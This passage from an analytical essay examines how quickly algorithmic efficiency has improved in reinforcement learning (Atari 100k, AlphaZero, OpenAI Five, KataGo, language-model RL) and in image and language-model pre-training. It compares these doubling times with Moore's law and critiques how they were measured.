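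The latest of those gains came from an estimate by gwern, who divided EfficientZero's mean score of 190%, reported in the first version of the paper, by MuZero's score of roughly 50%. This assumes that MuZero's score would keep rising in proportion to its training frames. If its training curve flattened, as Christiano suspected it would, MuZero would need more than four times as many frames to catch up. The previous record holder was also SPR, not MuZero. The same calculation with SPR gives a 2.8-fold gain in 16 months, or a doubling every 11 months, which is close to Dorner's trend.

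Christiano mainly argued that large jumps are more likely where few people are working. Large companies had little reason to care about learning an Atari game in two hours, and EfficientZero combined two known ideas, SPR's predictions and MuZero's search. The field's small size could also explain the later slowdown, since progress can stall when a few research groups move on. But the remaining games may also be harder. EfficientZero scored 2% of the human baseline on Seaquest and 0.1% on Private Eye, where rewards are too rare for an agent to learn much from 100,000 steps.

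### How reliable are the scores?

EfficientZero's median depends on very few games. With 26 games, the median is halfway between the 13th and 14th scores, which for EfficientZero are Q*bert at 102% and Pong at 116%. The next score down is Freeway at 74%. If EfficientZero had also scored 74% on Q*bert, its median would have fallen from 109% to 95%, just below DQN's. Ye and colleagues trained only three times per game, and they originally reported a median of 116%.

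The mean depends just as heavily on a few games. Breakout, at 1,432% of the human baseline, contributes 55 of the 194 percentage points in EfficientZero's mean, and Demon Attack contributes another 27.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* measured how much summary scores vary by chance. Agarwal and colleagues trained five Atari 100k agents 100 times on each game, then drew smaller sets of those runs to match the number used in ordinary papers. They found that reliable medians take about 50 to 100 runs. Using few runs also biases the median, and with five runs the bias for SPR was about three percentage points, more than a third of its advantage over an earlier method. Even when they compared SPR with itself, using 100 runs on each side, differences of 20% were possible.

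Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) because it varies much less between sets of runs than the median and ignores extreme results. The median also stays the same if an agent scores zero on nearly half the games, whereas the IQM would usually fall. But the IQM cannot correct for differences in how researchers test their agents, such as reporting the best score during training instead of the final one. CURL, a 2020 agent, appeared to beat van Hasselt and colleagues' retuned Rainbow partly for this reason. When Agarwal and colleagues tested the retuned Rainbow the same way as CURL, it scored far above CURL's published result.

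Errors of this size matter when comparing BBF with the 2026 agent, whose IQMs differ by 2%, but much less when comparing DQN with EfficientZero. Even if EfficientZero had needed 800,000 frames to match DQN, the gain would be 250-fold and the doubling time 10 months.

Korkmaz also argues that the best algorithm after 200 million frames may not be the best after 400,000. C51 has a slightly higher median than Dueling DQN after 200 million frames. But when Korkmaz trained both for 100,000 steps (400,000 frames) with settings from a 2020 paper, Dueling DQN had a median of 23% and C51 had 9%. This may be because learning a distribution, as C51 does, takes more data than learning an average. Korkmaz also proves, for a simplified kind of reinforcement learning, that a less flexible model can do better than a more flexible one with little data but worse with a lot. However, C51 had a slightly higher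 mean after 100,000 steps (31% to 29%), so the reversal is less clear than the medians suggest. BBF also shows that a very large network can do well with little data if its training prevents overfitting.

Dueling DQN dates from 2015, but its median score of 23% is higher than those published for SimPLe and Kielak's Rainbow. The early record on Atari 100k was therefore too low, and part of its later growth came from finding suitable settings for old algorithms. The rise to EfficientZero's 109% is 4.7-fold when measured from 23%, rather than 7.6-fold from 14%.

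None of these papers repeats Dorner's study. The closest is Schwarzer and colleagues' comparison on 55 games, which ends in 2023 and covers only a few algorithms. Extending Dorner's trend would require training curves for all 57 games from many recent agents, measured at his thresholds. Papers on Atari 100k usually cover 26 games and stop after 400,000 frames, so most of their agents never reach those thresholds.

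## Reinforcement learning measured in compute: Go, Dota 2 and language models

Gains in compute efficiency, unlike gains in sample efficiency, can be compared directly with Moore's law, because halving the number of arithmetic operations saves money in the same way as using a chip that costs half as much to run. Few researchers have measured these gains in reinforcement learning. The estimates for the board game Go and the video game Dota 2 give doubling times of weeks or months, but each comes from comparing only two systems. Most reinforcement learning now takes place in language models, but a doubling time for them cannot be calculated from the published data.

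### From AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Training brings the network's suggestions closer to the moves the search selected, and its estimates closer to the results of the games. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with nearly the same method.

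In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero needed eight times less compute than AlphaGo Zero to play Go equally well. AlphaZero's whole training run took 4.4 times fewer operations, and it drew level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 = 7.9

They put the two systems about a year apart, which gives a doubling time of four months.

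The factor of 4.4 comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the compute behind well-known AI systems. It measures compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, or roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days. AlphaZero's later run took about 400 and matched AlphaGo Zero after 220. OpenAI aimed for accuracy only within a factor of two or three. If the two estimates are each off by a factor of two in opposite directions, the true gain could be as low as 2-fold, with a doubling time of 12 months, or as high as 32-fold, with a doubling time of 2.4 months. If they are off by a factor of three, AlphaZero may have saved no compute.

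The comparison may also mix two versions of AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compares AlphaZero only with a version that had trained for three days, and mentions that DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for far longer. Using 1,700 petaflop/s-days in three days would have taken about twice the computing speed of AlphaZero's 5,000 specialised chips, so this compute estimate is probably for the longer run. In that case, the calculation compares all the compute used to train the stronger AlphaGo Zero with the compute AlphaZero needed to match the weaker one, and eightfold is too high.

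The one-year gap is also questionable. It is roughly the time between the two journal articles, but the AlphaZero preprint appeared in December 2017, less than two months after AlphaGo Zero. With that date, the same eightfold gain gives a doubling time of about two weeks.

DeepMind designed AlphaZero to work for several games, not to save compute, and so gave up some advantages specific to Go, such as learning from each position in eight rotated and mirrored forms. It did simplify training in one way, by always generating games with the latest network. AlphaGo Zero had used the best network so far, replacing it only when a new network beat it by a clear margin.

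### OpenAI Five and its rerun

Dota 2 is a strategy game between two teams of five players, and a match lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019 after ten months of training. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that it had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute by that match. OpenAI then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch using 150 petaflop/s-days. By the end of its training, Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so matching OpenAI Five may have taken less compute than that.

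The compute saving is about fivefold. Hernandez and Brown give the time between the two systems as two months, which implies a doubling time of 25 days. OpenAI's summary of their study gives three months, which implies 39 days. Neither interval is a good measure of how long the improvement took to develop. The first run began in June 2018 and Rerun in May 2019, so the doubling time from start to start is about four and a half months.

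Rerun used less compute mainly because the team had already worked out how to train the system during the first run. During those ten months, the developers of Dota 2 kept changing the game, and OpenAI kept changing what the system could observe and do. OpenAI also enlarged the network from 43 million weights to 158 million. Starting again after each change would have taken too much compute, so the team modified the trained network and continued training it, more than twenty times. Rerun used the final network, game version and training code from the first day. Berner and colleagues state that such a run would have been impossible at the outset, because the code and settings depended on what they had learned from the first run. Anyone who wanted the result without that knowledge would have needed the compute for both runs, 920 petaflop/s-days.

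Like the retuning of Rainbow, this saves resources for whoever trains the next system, but it is not evidence of a better learning algorithm, because both runs used PPO. PPO learns from recent play by a nearly identical version of the network, and it left little room to reduce the samples needed by using more compute, as Rainbow's retuning had done. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, so OpenAI aimed to use each about once.

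The 770 and 150 petaflop/s-days include only the operations for updating the network, which made up roughly 30% of the dollar cost. Choosing moves during the practice games made up another 30%, running the game 30%, and overheads the rest. The fivefold ratio applies to the total cost only if these shares were similar in both runs.

### KataGo

The largest reported saving in Go came from outside the big laboratories. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program built on AlphaZero's method. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF had taken about 74 GPU-years on the same type of GPU, so the saving is about 50-fold and did not come from better chips. Wu claims a saving of at least tenfold over Leela Zero, a replication of AlphaZero by volunteers.

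Much of the saving came from searching more selectively. A game of Go gives only one result from which to learn to judge who is winning, so that part of training benefits from many quick games, while learning which moves to suggest needs deep searches. AlphaZero simulated 800 continuations for every move. KataGo initially simulated 600 on a random quarter of the moves and 100 on the others, an average of 225, and learned move suggestions only from the deep searches. It could therefore play more than three games with the amount of search AlphaZero used for one.

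KataGo also gets more feedback from each game. Besides the winner, the network predicts the final score and which player will own each point on the board. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership feedback shows that the error was in that corner, which the result alone would not. Wu found that this still helped when KataGo was about as strong as human professionals. Other gains came from starting with a small network and enlarging it during training, and from inputs designed for Go.

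These methods may not work as well elsewhere. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that chess may need a different split of compute between finishing games and searching positions. KataGo's total training compute also grew despite the saving. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), its later networks trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as long as the one that overtook ELF, and became much stronger.

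### What a few months can show

| Comparison | Gain | Interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero, journal articles | 8× | about 12 months | 4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero, preprint | 8× | under 2 months | about 2 weeks |
| OpenAI Five to Rerun, Hernandez and Brown's dates | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |
| OpenAI Five to Rerun, start to start | 5× | 10.6 months | 4.5 months |
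| AlphaZero's method to KataGo | 50× | 14 to 35 months | 2.5 to 6 months |

The last row uses ELF's compute figure for AlphaZero's method. The interval runs from the AlphaZero preprint to either the first version or the last revision of the KataGo paper.

With intervals this short, choosing a different date changes the doubling time several-fold. The pairs are also a biased sample because, as with Agent57 and MEME, a laboratory can remove the waste in its first successful system only once. At Rerun's 25-day rate, a year of progress would bring an implausible gain of about 25,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown marked both rates with an asterisk for this reason and warned that the rates belong to a different regime from trends produced by a whole research community.

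Fixing the threshold at the first system's level can also understate progress, because it leaves out the advances that made that level possible. Hernandez and Brown guess that scaling a DQN-style system to AlphaGo's strength could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute. Efficiency records don't include that gain because nobody trained such a system.

A safer comparison is how long Moore's law would take to deliver the same gain. It would take 4.6 years to match the fivefold compute saving in Dota 2, six years to match AlphaZero's eightfold saving, and just over eleven to match KataGo's 50-fold saving. Even if no Go program after KataGo had needed less compute to train, progress since December 2017 would stay ahead of Moore's law until about 2029. With the more cautious factor of ten, Moore's law would have caught up in 2024. Progress in Go at this level has probably outpaced Moore's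 law in compute, although much depends on whether ELF was a fair measure of the compute AlphaZero's method needed.

### How language models learn by reinforcement

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, a stage called pre-training. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question or a programming task with tests, and writes several attempts, each a long chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. A program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, a widely used method, compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes count as +0.75 and the failures as −0.25 (GRPO then rescales these numbers). The update makes the tokens of the successful attempts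 more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the problem.

Each token is an action, so a single token is the closest equivalent of an Atari sample, though the reward arrives only after thousands of them. The model has to compute every token it writes, so samples on tasks like these are a form of compute, and the contrast between easily simulated samples and expensive robot samples largely disappears.

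Companies have rapidly increased this kind of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open example, used 100,000 GPU-hours of it, equivalent to 3.75% of its pre-training compute, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. OpenAI used over ten times as much for its reasoning model o3 as for the previous one, o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* pointed out that tenfold jumps every few months would soon reach the limit of what companies spend on training in total. These increases show growth in spending but don't measure how much each operation achieves.

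### Ord's case that it is inefficient

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning achieves little for the compute it uses. He compares how much information a model can receive per token. In pre-training, each token of text shows the model whether its prediction was right. This provides up to 16 bits at the start and about 3 bits later, when the model can already predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of 10,000 tokens ends in a single success or failure, which provides at most one bit. That is 30,000 times less per token than the 3 bits in pre-training. With a million tokens per attempt, as on long programming tasks, the factor is about three million.

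Even one bit is the best case, because it requires a success rate of 50%. In general, the result of an attempt with success probability p carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which falls to 0.47 when the model succeeds nine times out of ten and to 0.08 at 99 times out of a hundred. Making a fairly reliable model very reliable is thus especially expensive by this measure.

Ord lists reasons for caution. Both figures are upper limits that a model may not reach, and graded rewards can carry more than one bit. The bits also differ in value, since success at a task always matters for that task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly matters. He suspects that the shortage of information limits how broadly a model improves rather than how good it becomes at the tasks it is trained on.

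Ord's other argument, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, uses the results in two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, showing its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to think about its answers raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so Ord estimates that a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training compute. A later graph, for o3, shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

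He concludes that progress of this kind, which adds little to total training compute, is nearly over. When reinforcement learning made up 1% of training compute, a tenfold increase in it added less than 10% to the total. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more thinking time is often the more efficient way to raise a score but says the data are too sparse to support the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and the slopes are estimated from a handful of points. A simple calculation supports Epoch AI's doubt. At 33 points per 100-fold increase, a 60-point rise needs 4,300 times as much compute, not 10,000. The o3 graph gives 7,400. Differences of one or two points in the slope explain why these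 estimates differ so much.

In its reply, Epoch AI also argues that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise on it when it was a small part of spending. Laboratories have since built better and more varied training tasks, and published methods differ widely in how much they gain from extra compute. This inference is plausible, but Epoch AI does not estimate a rate of improvement.

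The cost of using a language model to reach a given level of performance seems to fall 5- to 10-fold a year, which means it halves every four to five months. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini took 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 did the same with 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. This decline also reflects better pre-training, cheaper chips and small models that imitate larger ones, so it cannot be used to measure the efficiency of reinforcement learning.

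Ord's slopes do not measure algorithmic progress either, since they show what more compute achieves with roughly the same method. Slow scaling makes a given improvement look larger when it is expressed in compute. Suppose a new method scores 5 points higher with the same compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the new method is equivalent to using 2.2 times as much compute. If the tenfold increase adds 30 points, it is equivalent to using only 1.5 times as much. Compute efficiency could therefore be doubling quickly even if Ord is right about scaling.

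### Controlled comparisons

The most useful public evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues, who spent over 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes on mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 problems, measured the share of attempts that solved them, and fitted this curve to each recipe:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the recipe approaches as compute C grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the recipe has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

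Khatri and colleagues combined the best options, all existing techniques, into a recipe called ScaleRL. Its ceiling of 61% was higher than those of four recipes from other developers' 2025 reports. In an early version of the recipe, calculating the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, because the programs that write attempts and those that update the network had been computing slightly different probabilities. Another change cut the time that GPUs spent idle, which counts as a gain here because they measure compute in GPU-hours rather than operations.

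Different ceilings make it hard to give a single efficiency figure, because the compute saved depends on the target pass rate. Suppose an older and a newer recipe differ only in their ceilings, 52% and 61%, with B = 2 for both. By the formula above, the newer one needs 1.3 times less compute to reach a pass rate of 40% and 3.2 times less to reach 51%. The older one cannot exceed 52% with any amount of compute. If the recipes were six months apart, the doubling time would be 15 months at the 40% threshold and under four months at 51%.

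The ranking of recipes can also reverse as compute increases. Allowing longer attempts (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) slowed learning at first but led to a higher pass rate in the end, and larger batches had a similar effect. These improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage over the old method changes with the amount of compute. In a test with a small compute budget, they would appear to make performance worse.

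One also cannot multiply together the gains that separate papers report. *RAPID* (Huang, Anupam and colleagues, 2025) cut the running time of reinforcement learning on small language models by 11% to 34% compared with other current methods. That gain alone would match Moore's law if those methods were 4 to 14 months old. But when Khatri and colleagues removed ScaleRL's components one at a time, most of the resulting recipes reached nearly the same ceiling, evidently because several components fix the same weaknesses. Even removing the 32-bit calculation made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model.

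Studies from 2026 mostly examine how to divide a given amount of compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the budget and then levels off. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds compute roughly fixed and varies how it is divided among model size, attempts, updates and answer checking. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained networks of several sizes at six budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations, ten times each, and rated agents by their results against each other. Its fitted law overestimated the best size by 31% in one case, but a network of the predicted size performed almost as well as the best. These studies show how to draw a reliable compute curve for one method, but measuring a trend requires curves for methods from different years.

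### Why there is no doubling time for language models

ScaleRL's comparison is the closest to Dorner's for Atari, and in principle one could read from its graph how many GPU-hours each recipe needs to reach a fixed pass rate. But the recipes span less than a year, and the creators of one of them ran the comparison on a single model. The resulting rate would be about as unreliable as those for Go and Dota 2.

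A sound estimate would need reinforcement learning recipes from at least three or four years, retuned with equal care and applied to the same pre-trained model. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, a larger model surpassed a smaller model's final performance using the same recipe and a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Comparing o1 with a model from 2026 would therefore attribute gains from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The estimate would also need full training curves, compared at several performance thresholds, and a count of all operations, including those used to generate and check the model's attempts.

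Training problems are harder to hold constant. If Epoch AI is right that much of the progress came from better tasks, an experiment with fixed tasks won't capture that progress, while one with varying tasks will measure improvements in both data and algorithms. Reporting results from both kinds of experiment would be best, but the laboratories that could do so keep their training curves confidential.

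Moore's law implies only a 2.2-fold gain between o1's announcement in September 2024 and December 2026. Differences between published recipes suggest that a larger gain in reinforcement learning is likely, but no public measurement covers this period.

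## Image recognition and language models

Researchers have tracked compute efficiency for longer in image recognition and language-model pre-training than in reinforcement learning. The compute needed to match a well-known image-recognition network halved about every 16 months from 2012 to 2019, and the most cited estimate of the halving time for language-model pre-training is about 8 months. Both rates exceed Moore's law. However, experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the rate for language models depends heavily on the amount of compute and on the older algorithm chosen as a baseline. At small scales, algorithms may have improved more slowly than chips.

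### Matching AlexNet with less compute

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, 1.28 million of them for training, that researchers have long used to compare image-recognition systems. AlexNet's performance on it in 2012 set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet, which put the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. They then trained later networks until each did as well, and counted the operations this training took. By 2019 the number of operations needed had fallen 44-fold, which means compute efficiency doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would give an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

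The two rates would be equal if AlexNet could have reached its own accuracy with a quarter of the compute. AlexNet trained for 90 passes over the photographs, but it had already reached 78.8% after 62. Stopping there would remove some of that margin, making the gain 30-fold and the doubling time about 17 months. AlexNet's training curve had flattened by then, and the same kind of flattening makes DQN's frame count on Atari uncertain.

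The tuning was also uneven. With the standard settings, many of the newer networks matched AlexNet on exactly the 31st pass, when the schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. Hernandez and Brown replaced this step with a smooth decline, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold, but they left AlexNet on its original schedule, so its compute requirement is probably too high. The newer networks' requirements are probably too high as well, because these networks were built to reach much higher accuracy and had little tuning for such a low target.

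The rate is nearly the same at a higher accuracy threshold. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, fell tenfold in about four years, with efficiency doubling every 17 months. In a public competition, the cost of training to the same accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. That much larger drop also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each processor.

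### Fewer passes and cheaper passes

The compute for one of these training runs is the number of passes over the photographs multiplied by the compute per pass. Hernandez and Brown list both factors for each network that held the record:

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in compute per pass | Total gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet, 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
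| ShuffleNet v1, 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2, 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0, 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

The number of passes over the training data is the clearest link between sample efficiency and compute efficiency. If every photograph shown to a network had to be new, as for an agent that learns from each sample once, sample efficiency would rise by the same factor as the number of passes fell. For GoogLeNet, that factor is 11, but each pass took 2.6 times as much compute, so total compute fell only 4.3-fold. The number of passes reached a record low in 2014 and did not fall further until 2019. Compute efficiency still rose almost sixfold between GoogLeNet and ShuffleNet v2, although ShuffleNet v2 needed more than twice as many passes.

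Over the whole seven years, the number of passes halved about every 19 months, while compute per pass halved only once. Most of the gain therefore came from learning more each time a photograph was shown. EfficientNet still went through all 1.28 million photographs four times, so no fewer had to be collected. In reinforcement learning terms, it needed fewer updates but the same number of samples.

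### A statistical estimate of nine months

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, obtained a faster rate without retraining anything. They collected more than a hundred published ImageNet results and fitted a formula that predicts a network's accuracy from its compute, its number of training images and its year of publication. Compute and year enter through the sum

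C = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

A higher C means higher accuracy. One year of algorithmic progress raises C by 0.159, while doubling the compute raises it by 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Algorithmic progress is therefore equivalent to doubling compute every 0.67 years, or 8 months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave an average of 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and, barely, the 24 months of Moore's law.

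One of the two reasons Erdil and Besiroglu give for the difference from 16 months is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low threshold, which old networks can reach with a little more compute. Their own figures only weakly support this. When they count only a network's best guess for each image, the halving time is 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, and 6.7 months at 80%. It falls steeply only near the highest accuracy any network had achieved, to 0.7 months at 88%, where old networks might need almost unlimited compute.

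Their other reason is that retrained networks benefit from modern software libraries, which hides some progress. But a faster library performs the same operations in less time, so it would affect a count of operations only if the count were estimated from training time. Erdil and Besiroglu mostly calculated theirs from the network's design. The simplest explanation may be that the data are too noisy to distinguish 9 months from 16.

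They also estimated whether newer algorithms need fewer training images, the closest counterpart to Dorner's sample efficiency. Their central estimate is that this efficiency improves at about the rate of Moore's law, but the confidence interval runs from a substantial decline to a doubling every six months. The nine-month rate is for savings in compute, so it doesn't confirm that sample efficiency improves at a similar speed.

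### How language models came to eight months

In pre-training, a model's score is usually its loss, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next. *Algorithmic progress in language models* collected losses for about 231 models on standard texts, mostly from Wikipedia. It starts from a known relation between the loss L, the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

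L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. To add algorithmic progress, the study lets each weight and each token become worth more every year, at rates it also fits. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up. If the weights needed for a given loss halve every T_N months and the tokens every T_D months, the doubling time for compute efficiency is

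T = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

The estimate is 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Even at 14.3 months, progress would be much faster than Moore's law.

The study extrapolates a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, though later papers often attach the same figure to 2012–2023. No pair of models in the data shows a gain close to that size, and the study warns that some innovations may help only large models and others only small ones. It also cannot separate better algorithms from better training text, since both reduce the number of tokens a model needs.

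The formula also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. But laboratories with more compute may have had better algorithms too, in which case the two effects are easy to confuse in a statistical fit. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Its author, Anson Ho, also led the original study and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

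### Removing one improvement at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

The model was a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in which each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. Most later refinements to it mattered little. Training took 17% more compute with an older activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, and 44% more with an older way of encoding word order. Rescaling the signals after each layer instead of before it took 87% more. Replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW, now the usual rule for updating weights,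 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.67. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

The gains also did not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four refinements together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although the separate results implied 3.55 times. LSTMs, the leading design before the Transformer, read text in order and carry a running summary forward. The full change from an LSTM to a Transformer gave a gain of 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that removing one part from a design built around it hurts performance more than adding that part originally helped. Rainbow's components depended on one another in a similar way.

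### An advantage that grows with scale

A factor of 7.9 is a long way from 22,000. To see whether the gains grow with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to about 20 and 29 million weights and fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of compute C:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer gains more from extra compute. When the Transformer's compute rises tenfold, the LSTM's must rise about 24-fold to keep up (10^(0.093/0.067)), so the Transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one.

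The later refinements had almost no such effect. A Transformer without them had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern version's. Only one other change in the reconstruction had an effect that depended strongly on scale. An influential 2020 paper had advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models and little on more text. A 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla, recommended increasing model size and the amount of text equally. Following the earlier advice reduced efficiency only slightly in small models but substantially in large ones.

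Extended to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the budget of a leading model in 2023, these curves give the following total:

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency | Share of the gain on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to the Transformer as trained in 2020 | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other improvements | 2.6× | 12% |
| **Together** | **about 3,360×** | **100%** |

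The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The percentages refer to logarithms because the factors multiply, so each doubling counts equally.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that their total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. However, they treat both totals as covering 2012 to 2023, while the estimate of 22,000 covers only the period from 2014. At a doubling time of 8.4 months, the total over eleven years would be about 54,000, which makes the gap 16-fold. Better training text could explain some of this gap, since their total leaves out gains from data.

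Their total is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ operations, and at less for the LSTMs, so the result for leading models depends on extending the lines by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still agree with the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations. A revision of the paper lowered the growth rate from 2.23× to 2.1× a year, which roughly halves the total over eleven years. LSTMs might also scale better with the kind of tuning that Transformers have received for years.

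The evidence that scale dependence exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. The curves already diverge within the range of the experiments, and the advantage must grow with scale as long as the exponents differ.

### Slower than Moore's law at small scale

The same reconstruction gives much slower progress for small models. At 10¹⁶ operations, about a million times less than the 2023 budget, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over a decade, a doubling time of 28 months. Moore's law brings a 32-fold gain in ten years. At the 2023 budget, the estimated algorithmic gain is 3,360-fold over eleven years, a doubling time of 11 months. Whether algorithms outpaced Moore's law therefore depends on the size of the model, even for the same list of inventions.

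The result for small models also depends on what counts as an algorithm. It includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the network, but excludes gains from better training text and better ways of dividing text into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues use other people's work to estimate these gains at up to threefold for better text and about 1.6-fold for better tokenization. Including both would bring the total gain at small scale to about 76-fold, which would again outpace Moore's law. They consider both estimates highly uncertain and leave them out of the main reconstruction.

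### One series of models, two rates of progress

When gains depend on scale, even a perfectly measured rate of progress depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts models that use the same algorithm but exponentially more training compute. For each model, they ask how many times more compute an older algorithm would need to match it.

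An ordinary Transformer always needs twice as much, so by this measure the algorithm improves by 0% a year. An LSTM falls further behind whenever the models grow, and the factor by which it trails rises 63% a year. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate Gundlach and colleagues use, the series looks like this:

| Year | Training compute | Advantage over an LSTM, relative to year 0 | Advantage over an ordinary Transformer |
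|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 2× |
| 1 | 4.1× | 1.6× | 2× |
| 2 | 17× | 2.7× | 2× |
| 5 | 1,160× | 11.5× | 2× |

A growth rate of 63% a year means a doubling every 17 months, which is faster than Moore's law, even though nothing new was invented after year 0. The figure is correct, because replacing the final model with an LSTM would take that much more compute. But it mostly reflects how quickly companies expanded their training runs. If they stopped expanding them, this kind of progress would stop too.

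Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, concludes that many past improvements to pre-training were scale-dependent, but treats this as only weak evidence that inferences from past to future progress are invalid. New inventions as important as the Transformer could, after all, appear at any time.

### Estimates for recent models

In most newer estimates, progress is considerably faster than one doubling every eight months. These estimates differ from the older ones in what they measure, and several cover post-training, which includes reinforcement learning.

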